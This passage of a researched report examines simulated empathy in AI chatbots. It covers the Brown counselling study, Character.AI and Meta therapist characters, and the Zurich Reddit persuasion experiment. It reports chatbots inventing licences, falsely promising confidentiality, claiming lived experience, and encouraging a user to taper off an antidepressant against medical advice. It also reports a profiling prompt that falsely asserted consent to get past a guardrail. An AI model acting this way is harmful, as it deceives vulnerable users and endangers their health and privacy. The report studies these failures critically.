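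The practitioners used professional judgement to identify deceptive empathy. They knew that a machine had written the replies, and they counted any reference the model made to a self as deceptive. Iftikhar and colleagues explain that such references must deceive "since there is no self to reference". On this definition, a chatbot that writes "I understand" deceives even if the reader believes nothing false. The study can show that models used such phrases and that practitioners objected to them, but the phrases count as deceptive by definition.

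No client took part in the simulated conversations, and the clients' lines were originally replies to a human. The researchers therefore could not observe whether anyone felt misled or came to depend on the chatbot. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 137 sessions contained each violation, and its analysis of the self-counselling sessions draws on the focus groups, not on the transcripts. No human counsellors were judged by the same standard, so we can't tell whether the models did worse than volunteers would have. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3, which are several generations old, and the psychologists all came from one country. The researchers point out that they tested models given instructions, not models trained further for therapy, as Therabot was.

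The practitioners also disliked replies that lacked warmth. One peer counsellor said that responses to suicidal thoughts "felt cold and sometimes dismissive". In another session, a client wrote at 3:30 a.m. that she was lonely and depressed, and the model replied that it couldn't help and that she should talk to someone who could. A psychologist called this "absolutely unethical", and wanted the model to give a crisis number "with empathy and compassion". A chatbot probably couldn't write compassionately without using some of the phrases that the study calls deceptive. The practitioners might answer that it shouldn't be counselling people at all, and the paper does argue against treating language models as therapists.

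The more convincing examples of harm involve how the models used sympathy. In one simulated session, a client believed that her father wished she had never been born. The model acknowledged her "very significant pain" and her feeling that she was a burden, but did not question the belief. All three psychologists said the model had made things worse. Such sycophancy from a model acting as a counsellor would be bad for the client whether or not she thought the machine cared.

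### What happens when people know

Researchers can test how much knowledge of the author matters by showing people the same reply under different labels. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), the largest test of this kind, reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written responses to their own emotional situations, attributed to either a human or an AI. Participants found the responses more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a human had written them. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI, even though nobody had suggested it. This is a problem for services like Koko, because users who know that volunteers can use a bot may discount the messages that volunteers write themselves.

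That design shows the label's negative effect, but not how it compares with the effect of the words' quality. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied both. They took patients' questions from a medical forum on Reddit and answers from physicians and ChatGPT, then labeled each answer as coming from a physician or a chatbot. Each of the 1,454 people in the final sample imagined being the patient and rated one answer from 1 to 5.

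| Actual author | Stated author | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

Labelling ChatGPT's answers as a chatbot's lowered their empathy rating by 0.35 points, while having ChatGPT write the answer instead of a physician raised the rating by about a point. When both were correctly labelled, participants trusted ChatGPT's answers more than physicians' answers. This matters for manipulation because a reader can know she is dealing with a machine and still trust it more than a professional. But the physicians were answering strangers on a forum, and their answers seemed far more rushed and contained less medical information, so some of the extra trust may reflect the information rather than the sympathy.

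In some experiments the label barely matters. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had people rate relationship advice written by humans or by GPT-4. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no statistically significant effect on any rating. But all eight averages were lowest under the AI label, so there was probably a small penalty that the study could not reliably detect. In the second experiment, they displayed the label on every page with an icon, and the AI label reduced ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60.

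The researchers strengthened the label because 288 of the original 931 participants could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author. They excluded these 288 people from the results. Even with the icon on every page, about one in six failed the check. On a real service, people who overlook or forget a label remain users, and a grieving person at night is probably less attentive to it than a paid participant.

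In all these experiments, participants were assigned a reply and could not choose its source. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between a human and an AI, both honestly labelled. In the first three of their four studies, participants picked the human 57% to 62% of the time. When they did pick the AI, they rated its responses higher and thought more effort had gone into them. Morris had argued that a machine's sympathy means less because it takes no time out of anyone's day, just as an e-card means less than a card from a shop. Wenger and colleagues' participants apparently judged effort by the text itself. The AI's advantage in ratings shrank a lot when the human replies came from a curated set that included trained crisis responders, so some of that advantage came from comparing ChatGPT with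 undergraduates.

### Does simulated empathy deceive?

Morris and the Brown team make the case that machine-written sympathy is deceptive. "I understand how painful this is" sounds like a report of something happening in the speaker. As far as anyone knows, this doesn't happen in a language model, so the sentence is false, and it is meant to make the reader feel close to someone. On this view, the sentence is still false when the reader is told that she is talking to an AI.

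The opposing case is that people don't treat such phrases as reports of feeling. A shop assistant who says "I'm sorry, we're out of that" isn't reporting sorrow, and readers of a chatbot could likewise take "I'm so sorry" as a polite acknowledgment of bad news. Someone who knows that the author is a machine and reads the phrase as a courtesy acquires no false belief, so it is hard to say that anyone has deceived her. Wenger and colleagues describe a related view, that what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted, whatever the source. That is an argument that simulated empathy is useful, but a useful message can still deceive.

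The labelling experiments are evidence against the view that expressions of sympathy are purely conventional. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* found that readers penalised responses labelled as AI-written mainly when those responses emphasised sharing the person's emotions and caring about them. If such expressions were only courtesies, it should hardly matter who wrote them. Readers seem to take them at least partly as claims about the author, and to discount them when told the author is a machine.

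This discounting is also evidence against the view that simulated empathy always deceives, because it means that people correct for what they know about the author. The correction looks incomplete. Festor and colleagues asked whether "the author seems to experience similar emotions or situations" as the person seeking advice. In the second experiment, the average answer was 3.41 out of 5 for texts labelled human and 3.08 for texts labelled AI. A reader who fully applied the AI label might answer 1. But because the question used the word "seems", many participants may have been describing the style of the writing rather than stating a belief about a machine's emotions. A better test would ask them directly whether the author felt sorry for anyone.

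Interviews suggest that people react differently to simulated empathy. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for coping with stress, one participant found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying. Another could tell it was a bot, but felt that it was "trying to be understanding". The first was plainly not deceived. The second may have been slightly deceived, since a bot does not try to understand anyone the way a friend does, or may just have been using ordinary language for a program that responded well. Morris himself asked ChatGPT to act as if it cared about him, and felt "a little bad" when it later admitted that it couldn't, so the pretence worked on him even though he had requested it.

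The Brown study's definition groups these phrases together, but they imply different things about the speaker. "That sounds hard" implies nothing about the speaker's feelings. "I understand" is ambiguous, and a model that accurately restates a problem arguably does understand it, in the sense of grasping the point. "I can wholeheartedly empathize" implies that the speaker has a feeling, and an AI label only partly corrects that impression. "I've been there" implies a past experience, and no convention makes that true of a machine.

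The Koko messages complicate this further because a person sent them. A volunteer who read a stranger's post, felt sorry and sent the drafted reply "I hear you" was expressing a real feeling in someone else's words, as people do with greeting cards. But the recipient couldn't tell whether her message came from a volunteer like that or from one who had clicked through a dozen drafts without reading them.

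One of the Brown study's psychologists explained that they might tell a patient who reports trouble sleeping, "I've had some sleepless nights myself." Therapists use such small disclosures to make a patient's experience feel normal. The statement is true if the therapist has had such nights, but a chatbot that imitates the technique has to make them up.

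## Chatbot characters that say they are therapists

Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio let anyone create a chatbot character and offer it to strangers, and many people have used them to create therapists. Between April 2025 and January 2026, journalists and consumer groups posed as patients and recorded what these characters told them. The characters made up licences and promised confidentiality that the platforms don't provide. Two of them eventually helped a supposed patient plan how to come off an antidepressant without a doctor.

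Creating such a character requires no knowledge of therapy. On Character.AI, the creator fills in a name, a tagline, a description, a greeting, a voice and some search tags. The company's language model writes all the character's messages after the greeting, so the creator has little control over them.

### False credentials

In April 2025, the journalist Samantha Cole told an AI Studio therapist character on Instagram that she was severely depressed. It sympathised and, when she asked about its qualifications, claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and over ten years of experience, according to 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*. It gave her a licence number and offered to help her check it before they discussed her depression. A human impostor would be unlikely to make that offer, so a patient might take it as proof and not check. Cole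 questioned therapy characters for weeks, including some she had made, and most of them listed invented credentials when pressed.

*In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* is a complaint that the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other organisations sent to regulators in June 2025. Testers talked to the most popular therapist character on each platform. Meta's character, "Therapyy", claimed licences in Washington DC, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 more jurisdictions. It offered a "secure link" to the evidence, but the page didn't exist. The Federation notes that the tester's device was often in Washington and Maryland and that the tester had lived in New York, but it doesn't establish that Meta used location data. Whether or not Meta did, a patient would find a licence from her own state more reassuring than one from elsewhere.

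Character.AI's most popular therapist character had over 46 million interactions, and its tagline described it as a licensed CBT therapist. It claimed two professional credentials and a career going back to 1999. It then refused to give a licence number, saying its profession's code of ethics forbade it. That was also false, but refusing may have sounded more professional than giving a number.

In the most revealing test, the Federation created its own character on Character.AI, named it "Trauma therapist" and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. A tester then told the character they were glad to see it was licensed, and asked for its licence numbers. The character claimed to be licensed in North Carolina and gave a number that is not in the state's register. The tester's message assumed that the character had a licence, and language models tend to go along with what users assume,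 so one exchange can't show how often the character would have made the claim unprompted. But the test does weaken the excuse that any deception is the fault of whoever wrote the character's description, because this description said the character was unlicensed.

The Federation also put its questions to ChatGPT, which claimed neither a licence nor confidentiality. So a company can train a chatbot not to make these claims, at least when a user asks directly. This is harder for a role-play platform, because the same honesty would spoil a conversation with a pirate or detective character.

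### A longer test of five characters

The 2025 tests were mostly short exchanges about credentials and privacy. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, studied how therapist characters behave over a long conversation. Ellen Hengesbach works for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, and Ben Winters for the Consumer Federation of America. They chose the four most-used general therapist characters on Character.AI and the most-used psychiatrist character. One researcher had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each, using a free account and the platform's default model.

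The researcher played the same invented person every time, an adult with anxiety and depression who had trouble getting up and concentrating at work. A psychiatrist had recently switched this person to a different antidepressant, and neither the new drug nor the psychiatrist seemed to be helping. The script had the person say that the psychiatrist was wrong and was messing things up. Many real patients feel this way, some with good reason. A competent therapist would take the complaint seriously, explore it and refer the patient back to the prescriber or to another one.

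### Promises of confidentiality

The researcher asked each character whether it would share what it heard. All five said the conversation was confidential, and one added, "That's a promise." The psychiatrist character said it would make an exception if it believed someone was at risk of harm, as real clinicians do. This made its answer more convincing but not more accurate.

Character.AI's terms reserve the right to "commercialize and otherwise use" whatever people submit to its characters. The company collects their chats, as well as voice recordings if they use the voice features, and Hengesbach and Winters found no way to keep conversations from being used to train its models. According to an automated summary by Terms.Law (2026), the privacy policy in force from July 2026 still allows this. The Meta character in the Federation's complaint made stronger claims about privacy than any of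 the five, saying that the law protected the conversation and that it complied with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Meta has used the contents of chatbot conversations to target advertising since December 2025.

The data practices are ordinary. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, which analyzed the policies of six leading American developers, found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. A therapist character differs in promising that chats are private. Character.AI tells users to treat everything its characters say as fiction. That is fair for a character's invented childhood or consulting room, but the user's secrets are real, and a real company stores them. A user could understand that the therapist is fictional and still believe that the chat is private.

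How much harm the promise does depends partly on what people disclose because of it. No study has tested that directly, but Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) come close in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. They interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathic. Almost all described its empathy as a programmed imitation, and most thought it could neither share their feelings nor care about them. Almost all still said they had told chatbots more when they perceived empathy, sometimes about grief or trauma. They felt understood when the chatbot remembered details or noticed feelings they hadn't named. One woman had talked to a chatbot at length about her father's death, and it connected her feelings to things she had told it before.

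Some participants found disclosure easier because they knew they were talking to a program. One said he might tell ChatGPT more than he would tell a person because he wouldn't feel embarrassed. A notice that the therapist is an AI may therefore do little to protect privacy, and it could even encourage people like him to disclose more. Most participants took no steps to protect themselves. A few assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would take better care of their data, a mistake that a promise of confidentiality encourages. Another participant worried most that medical privacy law binds health professionals but not chatbots, a worry that a character would remove by claiming to comply with HIPAA.

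The interviews can't establish that empathy caused the disclosures, because they rely on the recollections of a small group, and Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot. They cite better evidence of cause from earlier experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which participants disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. Empathy can also backfire. Two interviewees felt manipulated when a chatbot responded to their frustration with sympathy but left the problem unsolved.

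### How the characters created closeness

Between lines of dialogue, the psychiatrist character described itself putting down its pen, setting its notebook aside, leaning forward and meeting the user's eyes. Several replies included "a soft pause". When a human therapist looks up from her notes, it is a sign of attention because she could have kept writing, but a language model can just as easily generate a steady gaze in every message. Such stage directions are a convention of online role-play, and people who use Character.AI for stories presumably enjoy them. In this conversation, though, they accompanied advice about a real drug. After saying that coming off the medication was about "choosing yourself", the character narrated another soft pause and told the user it was proud of them.

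The app adds its own cues. Three dots appear while the model generates a reply, as they do when a friend is typing, and the messages have no times or dates. After the conversation, Character.AI emails the user to say that the therapist has sent a message. In the 2025 test, the Federation received emails promoting ten therapist characters and was still receiving them 18 days after the tester stopped.

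Praise for courage affected the subject of the conversation more directly. When the user in the 2026 test wanted to stop taking the antidepressant, the character labelled Therapist 1 introduced the idea of bravery, replying that there was "a bravery in that honesty and yearning". The user then mentioned having struggled to find the courage to stop, and the character applied the praise to stopping the drug, saying that it admired "the bravery and strength behind that choice". Courage does not change withdrawal symptoms, but a patient who has heard that stopping is brave may feel that calling her psychiatrist would be a failure of nerve.

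Some characters also claimed to have suffered themselves. In STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025), Hengesbach describes posing as the same dissatisfied patient to a character named "Therapist", apparently Therapist 1. It told her, "I've lived pieces of this too", a line that appears on the cover of *No license required*. It also said it knew "what it feels like to exist in emotional quiet". Numbness was among her invented patient's complaints, so the character was claiming the user's own symptom.

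Hengesbach found this creepy and wanted to close her laptop. She reflected that the words had some connection to experience, since the model had learned from what real people wrote about their lives. That explains why the sentence sounds right, but none of those people was talking to her. Her reaction is also a poor guide to how a patient would react, because she wasn't numb and wasn't at risk of losing anyone's sympathy.

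Therapist 3 made a more specific false claim of experience, saying it had been "stuck" on a medication everyone called right and that this made it feel too broken for doctors to fix. A user deciding whether to trust her own prescription would take this as evidence from a second patient whose doctors got it wrong. The invented story gives her a reason to distrust her doctor, while the warmer claim to have "lived pieces of this" only invites trust in the chatbot.

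### How one character sided with the user against the doctor

Therapist 1 began fairly well. At the 48th message, the user suggested that maybe they should stop the medication. The character said it was all right to wonder about that, but asked about side effects and whether the user had been open with their doctor. It asked to talk carefully before anything else happened.

Fifteen messages later, the user said they wanted to stop and go back to how things had been. This time the character praised the user's bravery and didn't mention the doctor. At the 68th message, the user asked directly whether stopping was a good idea, and the character again urged caution. It warned about withdrawal and said that stopping safely often means doing it slowly under a doctor's guidance. It also suggested finding a new psychiatrist or therapist who would "truly hear" the user's concerns. That advice is defensible,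 though the character had heard only the user's side.

By about the 97th message, the user was asking how to taper off the drug, and the character provided a plan without referring to a doctor. Eleven messages later, the user asked whether this was the right decision. The user had asked almost the same question at message 68, but this time the character answered "Yes." It acknowledged the risks and said "we'll watch for them together", although it could not examine anyone or prescribe anything.

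At about the 115th message, the user hesitated and said that their psychiatrist thought the medication was good for them. The character replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment," and asked what the user's heart and body said. Five messages later, it advised them to trust their instincts because the doctor didn't seem to be acknowledging their real experience. The character had never spoken to the doctor, and its only information about the treatment came from the user.

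The psychiatrist character took longer to support stopping the medication. When the user first raised the idea, at message 56, it warned firmly about withdrawal and relapse. At about message 79 it questioned whether the user had really been better before the medication "or just quieter in your pain", which is a good question for a therapist to ask. At about message 92 it still said the user shouldn't make changes alone. It first praised the decision to come off the drug at around message 149, when it also offered to plan it with the user. Later it said the risks were worth it.

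### Why guardrails weaken in long conversations

At the start of a conversation, the model has little text to continue beyond the character's description and greeting, so its replies depend mostly on habits from training, including referring people to their doctors. After a hundred messages, most of the text is the conversation itself. In the conversation with Therapist 1, the therapist had repeatedly told the patient that her medication was taking something away from her. A sudden warning would be out of character, so the model becomes less likely to write one.

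Hengesbach and Winters quote two companies, neither of them Character.AI, on how long conversations affect chatbots. The head of an Anthropic team that studies its models' behavior said that as a conversation grows, the natural reply "is swayed by what's already been said" more than by the model's initial idea of how an assistant behaves. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long ones.

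The user's hesitation at message 115 fits this explanation. A chatbot that agreed with the latest message would have supported the user's second thoughts. Therapist 1 argued against them, as if defending the position built up over the previous fifty messages. This is worse than ordinary sycophancy in one respect, because the chatbot may keep arguing for a patient's earlier position after she changes her mind.

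There may also be a simpler cause. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and Character.AI includes better memory in its paid subscription. On a free account, the model may no longer have been able to read some of the early conversation, including the warnings. Nobody outside the company could tell from the transcripts whether this happened.

The test can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from that of its content. After the question in message 48, the user complained about the drug, announced a decision and, a hundred messages later, asked how to carry it out. That second question puts more pressure on a guardrail than the first, wherever it comes in a conversation. One useful control would be to ask for a tapering plan in the first message. Another would be to chat about gardening for a hundred messages before raising the medication. If the character refused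 in both cases, the build-up of complaints would be the most likely explanation.

Repeating the test would make the result firmer, even without controls. A chatbot's replies vary, so a second conversation with Therapist 1 might have gone better or worse. Only two of the five characters produced plans for coming off the drug, though all five flattered the user to some degree. In her STAT essay, Hengesbach says she wanted to find out how far the character would go, and she doesn't present her experience as typical. She and Winters also work for organisations that campaign for regulation, and they chose which excerpts to print. They did establish that a very popular character could reach this point with a user who did little more than complain and ask questions. To find out how often it happens, researchers would need to run the same conversations many times and have them rated by clinicians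 who don't know the study's purpose.

The usage figures give only a rough idea of how many people might be exposed. Therapist 1 had 7.3 million interactions in January 2026. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports most of the interaction figures in the Federation's complaint as message counts. If Therapist 1's figure also counts messages, it would amount to about 49,000 conversations of 150 messages each, or many more short ones in which the guardrails might have held.

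### How the companies responded

Meta changed its characters within weeks of Cole's first article. 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists* reports that when she went back in June 2025, several characters now refused to give licence numbers. When asked whether they were licensed therapists, they gave a scripted reply that they weren't. The script appeared to depend on the phrase "licensed therapist", because a character called "Mafia CEO" gave the same gentle reply about talking through her feelings. A therapist character that Cole had made herself still sent a licence number, and it described its extensive training when she asked what qualified it to help.

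Another character said that its provisional licence had expired and that it now offered only "supportive listening". The new guardrail had stopped it from claiming a current licence but had left its invented career in place, so it made up the expiry to explain the change. A filter that matches particular phrases can remove a false credential and still leave users believing that the character is a trained therapist. To correct that belief, the character would have to say that it is a chatbot and has never held a licence.

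Meta did not comment on the record. Four Democratic senators had written to the company that month after their staff reproduced many of Cole's results. Among other things, they asked who would own and profit from the "intimate thoughts" that users share with chatbots they mistake for friends or therapists, according to Senator Cory Booker's office.

Character.AI defends its characters as fiction. In a 2026 statement to NPR, the company said that they are for entertainment and role-play, that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, and that it warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. Hengesbach and Winters confirm that the warnings exist. A conversation with a therapist character opens with a notice that this is not a real person or a licensed professional. That notice, which contradicts the character's false credential, disappears once the user starts writing, so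 she can't see it if the character later tells her to disregard her doctor. A more general reminder to treat everything as fiction stays below the text box.

The company's largest change was to ban people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from late November 2025, after lawsuits by families of teenagers who had died or come to harm. Fortune (2025) reports that the company described the ban as a precedent for teen safety, and that Meta introduced controls that let parents block their children from its AI characters. These measures may protect teenagers, but Hengesbach and Winters ran their test as an adult, and adults can still talk to the therapist characters.

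Both companies already had rules that seem to forbid these characters. Meta's terms prohibit users from soliciting professional advice from its AIs, and Character.AI's prohibit content that seeks to provide medical advice. By May 2026, Character.AI's guidelines did not allow users to "seek to receive or provide" such advice, according to ConductAtlas' *Professional Advice Prohibition*. Under a literal reading, a depressed user who asks a therapist character about her medication breaks the rules, while the character remains in the search results.

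The Federation noted that Character.AI already blocks some characters, such as Superman and Adolf Hitler, and asked it to do the same for licensed professions. That would remove the most blatant cases, but a creator could still name a character "North" and describe it as a wise listener. The character might then claim a licence in conversation, as the Federation's "unlicensed" therapist did. Blocking names would have to be combined with training the model to tell the truth about itself when someone sincerely asks. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character that had posed as a psychiatrist and given a fake state licence number, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026).

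## AI accounts that posed as survivors and counsellors on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used accounts to post comments written by language models on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers wanted to measure how well AI changes people's minds when they don't know it is there. Forum members saw no reminder to treat the comments as fiction, whereas Character.AI displays one in chats with a therapist character that claims to have suffered like its user. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting their data, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025.

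On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters who change their minds, even partly, award the commenter a "delta". These deltas gave the researchers a public record of successful persuasion.

### How the researchers ran the accounts

The procedure comes from *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous abstract that the researchers later withdrew. Software first dropped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

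- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised:** another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models that wrote the replies received these guesses too.
- **Community aligned:** the writer was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

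For each post, the models wrote sixteen candidate replies. Another model judged these in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers said they read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprints the prompt for the profiling step, which falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The sentence was probably there to stop a guardrail from blocking the profiling.

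According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the team started with 34 accounts, and within two weeks Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 of them, so they could still post but other members couldn't see their comments. The remaining 13 together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day.

### The invented lives

An AI model, rather than the researchers, seems to have invented the survivor. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison quotes a prompt from the researchers' planning documents. It forbade lying about "facts and real events", but told the model it was "allowed to make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". This left the choice of persona to the models, and the tournament may have favoured the more moving ones. It still counts as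 intended manipulation, because the researchers permitted the personas and, by their own account, read each comment before posting it.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces the survivor's comment, which appeared under a post about sexual violence against men. The narrator says he was 15 and the woman who abused him was 22, and that she had "targeted me and several other kids". He agrees with the poster that male victims deserve attention, but not at women's expense. He also plays down his own injury, writing "I'm not especially a victim in any real sense of the word", and ends with a smiley face. A man who really was abused at 15 could have taken the comment as another survivor's opinion of how much the abuse should hurt.

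The forum's moderators listed other personas in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). One account posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and another as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes another that argued against a ban on paid surrogacy and claimed to have been a surrogate mother.

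In each case, the invented life story suits the argument. A false claim of experience gives readers evidence they can't check and makes disagreement awkward. Someone who wants to ban paid surrogacy can easily dispute a statistic about it, but will hesitate to tell a former surrogate that she was exploited.

### How often the accounts claimed an identity or experience

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. They found that the accounts adopted an identity in 42.9% of these comments, appealed to experience in 64.7% and to credentials in 3.9%, and cited outside sources such as laws and research in 74.8%.

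The figure for experience is less alarming than it sounds, because the category covers any first-person claim based on direct experience, even a remark about the writer's commute. It includes 991 comments, but only 657 comments adopted an identity, so at least 334 appealed to experience without claiming to be any particular sort of person. Jaidka and Ahmed also group survivors with immigrants and veterans, so readers can't tell from their totals how many comments came from supposed survivors of abuse. The figure for credentials may miss some false professionals. That category covers formal education, training and expertise, and a comment that begins "I work at a domestic violence shelter" might well be counted under experience instead.

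A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, did all the coding. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors. For appeals to authority, which include experience and credentials, they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme. They quote the openings of two comments that the model coded as appeals to experience, one about school detention and one about immature 25-year-olds. Neither opening contains a first-person claim. Such a claim may come later in the comments, but the true share could be lower than 64.7%.

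Human members also argue from personal experience. Most human comments in earlier samples from the forum did not appeal to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. The AI accounts appealed to both much more often, although nobody has yet compared their comments with human comments from the same threads.

### How many minds the accounts changed

The researchers compared their accounts with human members who replied directly to a post. They counted a human reply as successful if it led to a delta anywhere in the discussion below it.

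| Author | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Human comments rarely earn deltas on this forum. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a collection of about a million comments from 2013 to 2015, in which posts drew 50 comments on average and about one comment in ninety earned a delta. Most human comments are presumably casual, so the average member is a weak comparison. But the researchers who ran the AI accounts also compared them with regular members who had already earned at least 30 deltas, and the personalised condition did better than 98% of them.

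The team invaded posters' privacy by profiling them, with no detectable benefit. The personalised replies beat the generic ones by about one percentage point, which is far too little to distinguish from chance in a sample this small.

Published totals for the comments differ. The moderators and most newspapers put the number at about 1,700, while The Decoder gives an exact count of 1,783. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the 1,532 comments in the released archive, which covers 33 of the 34 accounts. The missing account may explain part of the 251-comment gap between the archive and The Decoder's count, and comments that had already disappeared may explain the rest, but no published source confirms this.

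The success rates come from a much smaller set. In the abstract, the researchers count 1,061 posts on which the accounts commented, but they exclude posts that were later deleted, which leaves 478. The released comments alone cover 1,515 threads, so even the 1,061 figure is incomplete. The researchers described the experiment as still running at the time, and they may also have left out comments by the shadow-banned accounts.

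These exclusions matter because The Decoder reports 137 deltas in total, or 7.7% of all 1,783 comments. That is less than half the success rate for the personalised condition, though still nearly three times the human baseline. The 7.7% figure understates the AI's success if it includes comments that nobody could see. The higher figures could overstate it if posters who had awarded a delta were less likely to delete their posts. It isn't clear whether the researchers also removed deleted posts from the human baseline.

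### Whether a survivor's story persuades

These figures don't show whether posing as a survivor made replies more persuasive. The researchers randomised how they trained the models and what information they gave them about the poster, but not whether a reply included an invented life story. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the wording of the comments and did not compare deltas for those with and without a persona. Willison points out that the use of invented life stories also undermines the comparison with humans. The results might show only that debaters who can make up a life story, human or machine, do better than those who have to stick to their own.

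Other research suggests that people may be moved less by hearing someone else's story than by telling their own. In deep canvassing, a method that has durably reduced prejudice against transgender people, canvassers encourage voters to reflect on their own experiences. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people discussed controversial topics with a chatbot or read a fixed statement. Opinions barely changed overall, but when a participant or the chatbot did shift, the participant had most often told a personal story. If people are moved mainly by telling their own stories, an invented survivor might have the most influence when it gets a real survivor to confide in it. The Zurich accounts had few chances to do this because they posted hardly more than one comment per thread.

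Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide more direct evidence. They asked people to change strangers' opinions about British policies in text conversations. In 71% of the conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and the study grouped stories with several other techniques. Also, unlike people, who can tell only the stories they have, a model can make one up to fit the person it is answering.

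*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a prompt that led an AI to make more inaccurate claims did not make it more persuasive. This is a weak test of whether lying helps an AI persuade, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. It also concerned lies about facts, not life stories.

These studies suggest that the survivor persona explains only a small part of the accounts' success. The accounts also posted fluent replies of about 226 words, usually quickly, and another model picked each reply as the best of sixteen drafts. A persona probably matters more in a thread about sexual violence than in one about teachers' pay, but nobody has tested that.

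### How much opinion AI can move

An AI can persuade people without claiming a false past. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them, but the AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. In a separate test, an AI and professional canvassers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and the canvassers raised them by less than 7 pence.

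The AI seems to have won the debates by making so many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The Zurich researchers did no such follow-up, and a delta records only what someone thought at the time, so some of the 137 people who awarded one may well have returned to their earlier views.

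A persuader also has to reach people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers instructed it to argue quietly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support by about 1 percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero on that measure. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against the person's view moved support by 21 points.

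The covert campaign failed partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it do so. Users who were likely to see more of these arguments did not change their minds more than others. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers for very little gain.

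That is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into a conversation about holiday plans, but less so about forums. Users in the study by Velez and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI but didn't know its aim. Users of r/ChangeMyView expected commenters to try to persuade them, but didn't know that some of the commenters were the Zurich team's AI accounts. Those accounts also didn't have to wait for a chance to argue, because posters had asked for arguments. In these respects, their comments were more like the open conversation that moved opinion by 21 points than the covert campaign that moved it by 1. A survivors' forum would offer similar opportunities. Someone who asks there whether to report an assault wants a reply, and she will probably give most weight to one from a person who has faced the same decision.

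### The dispute over the experiment

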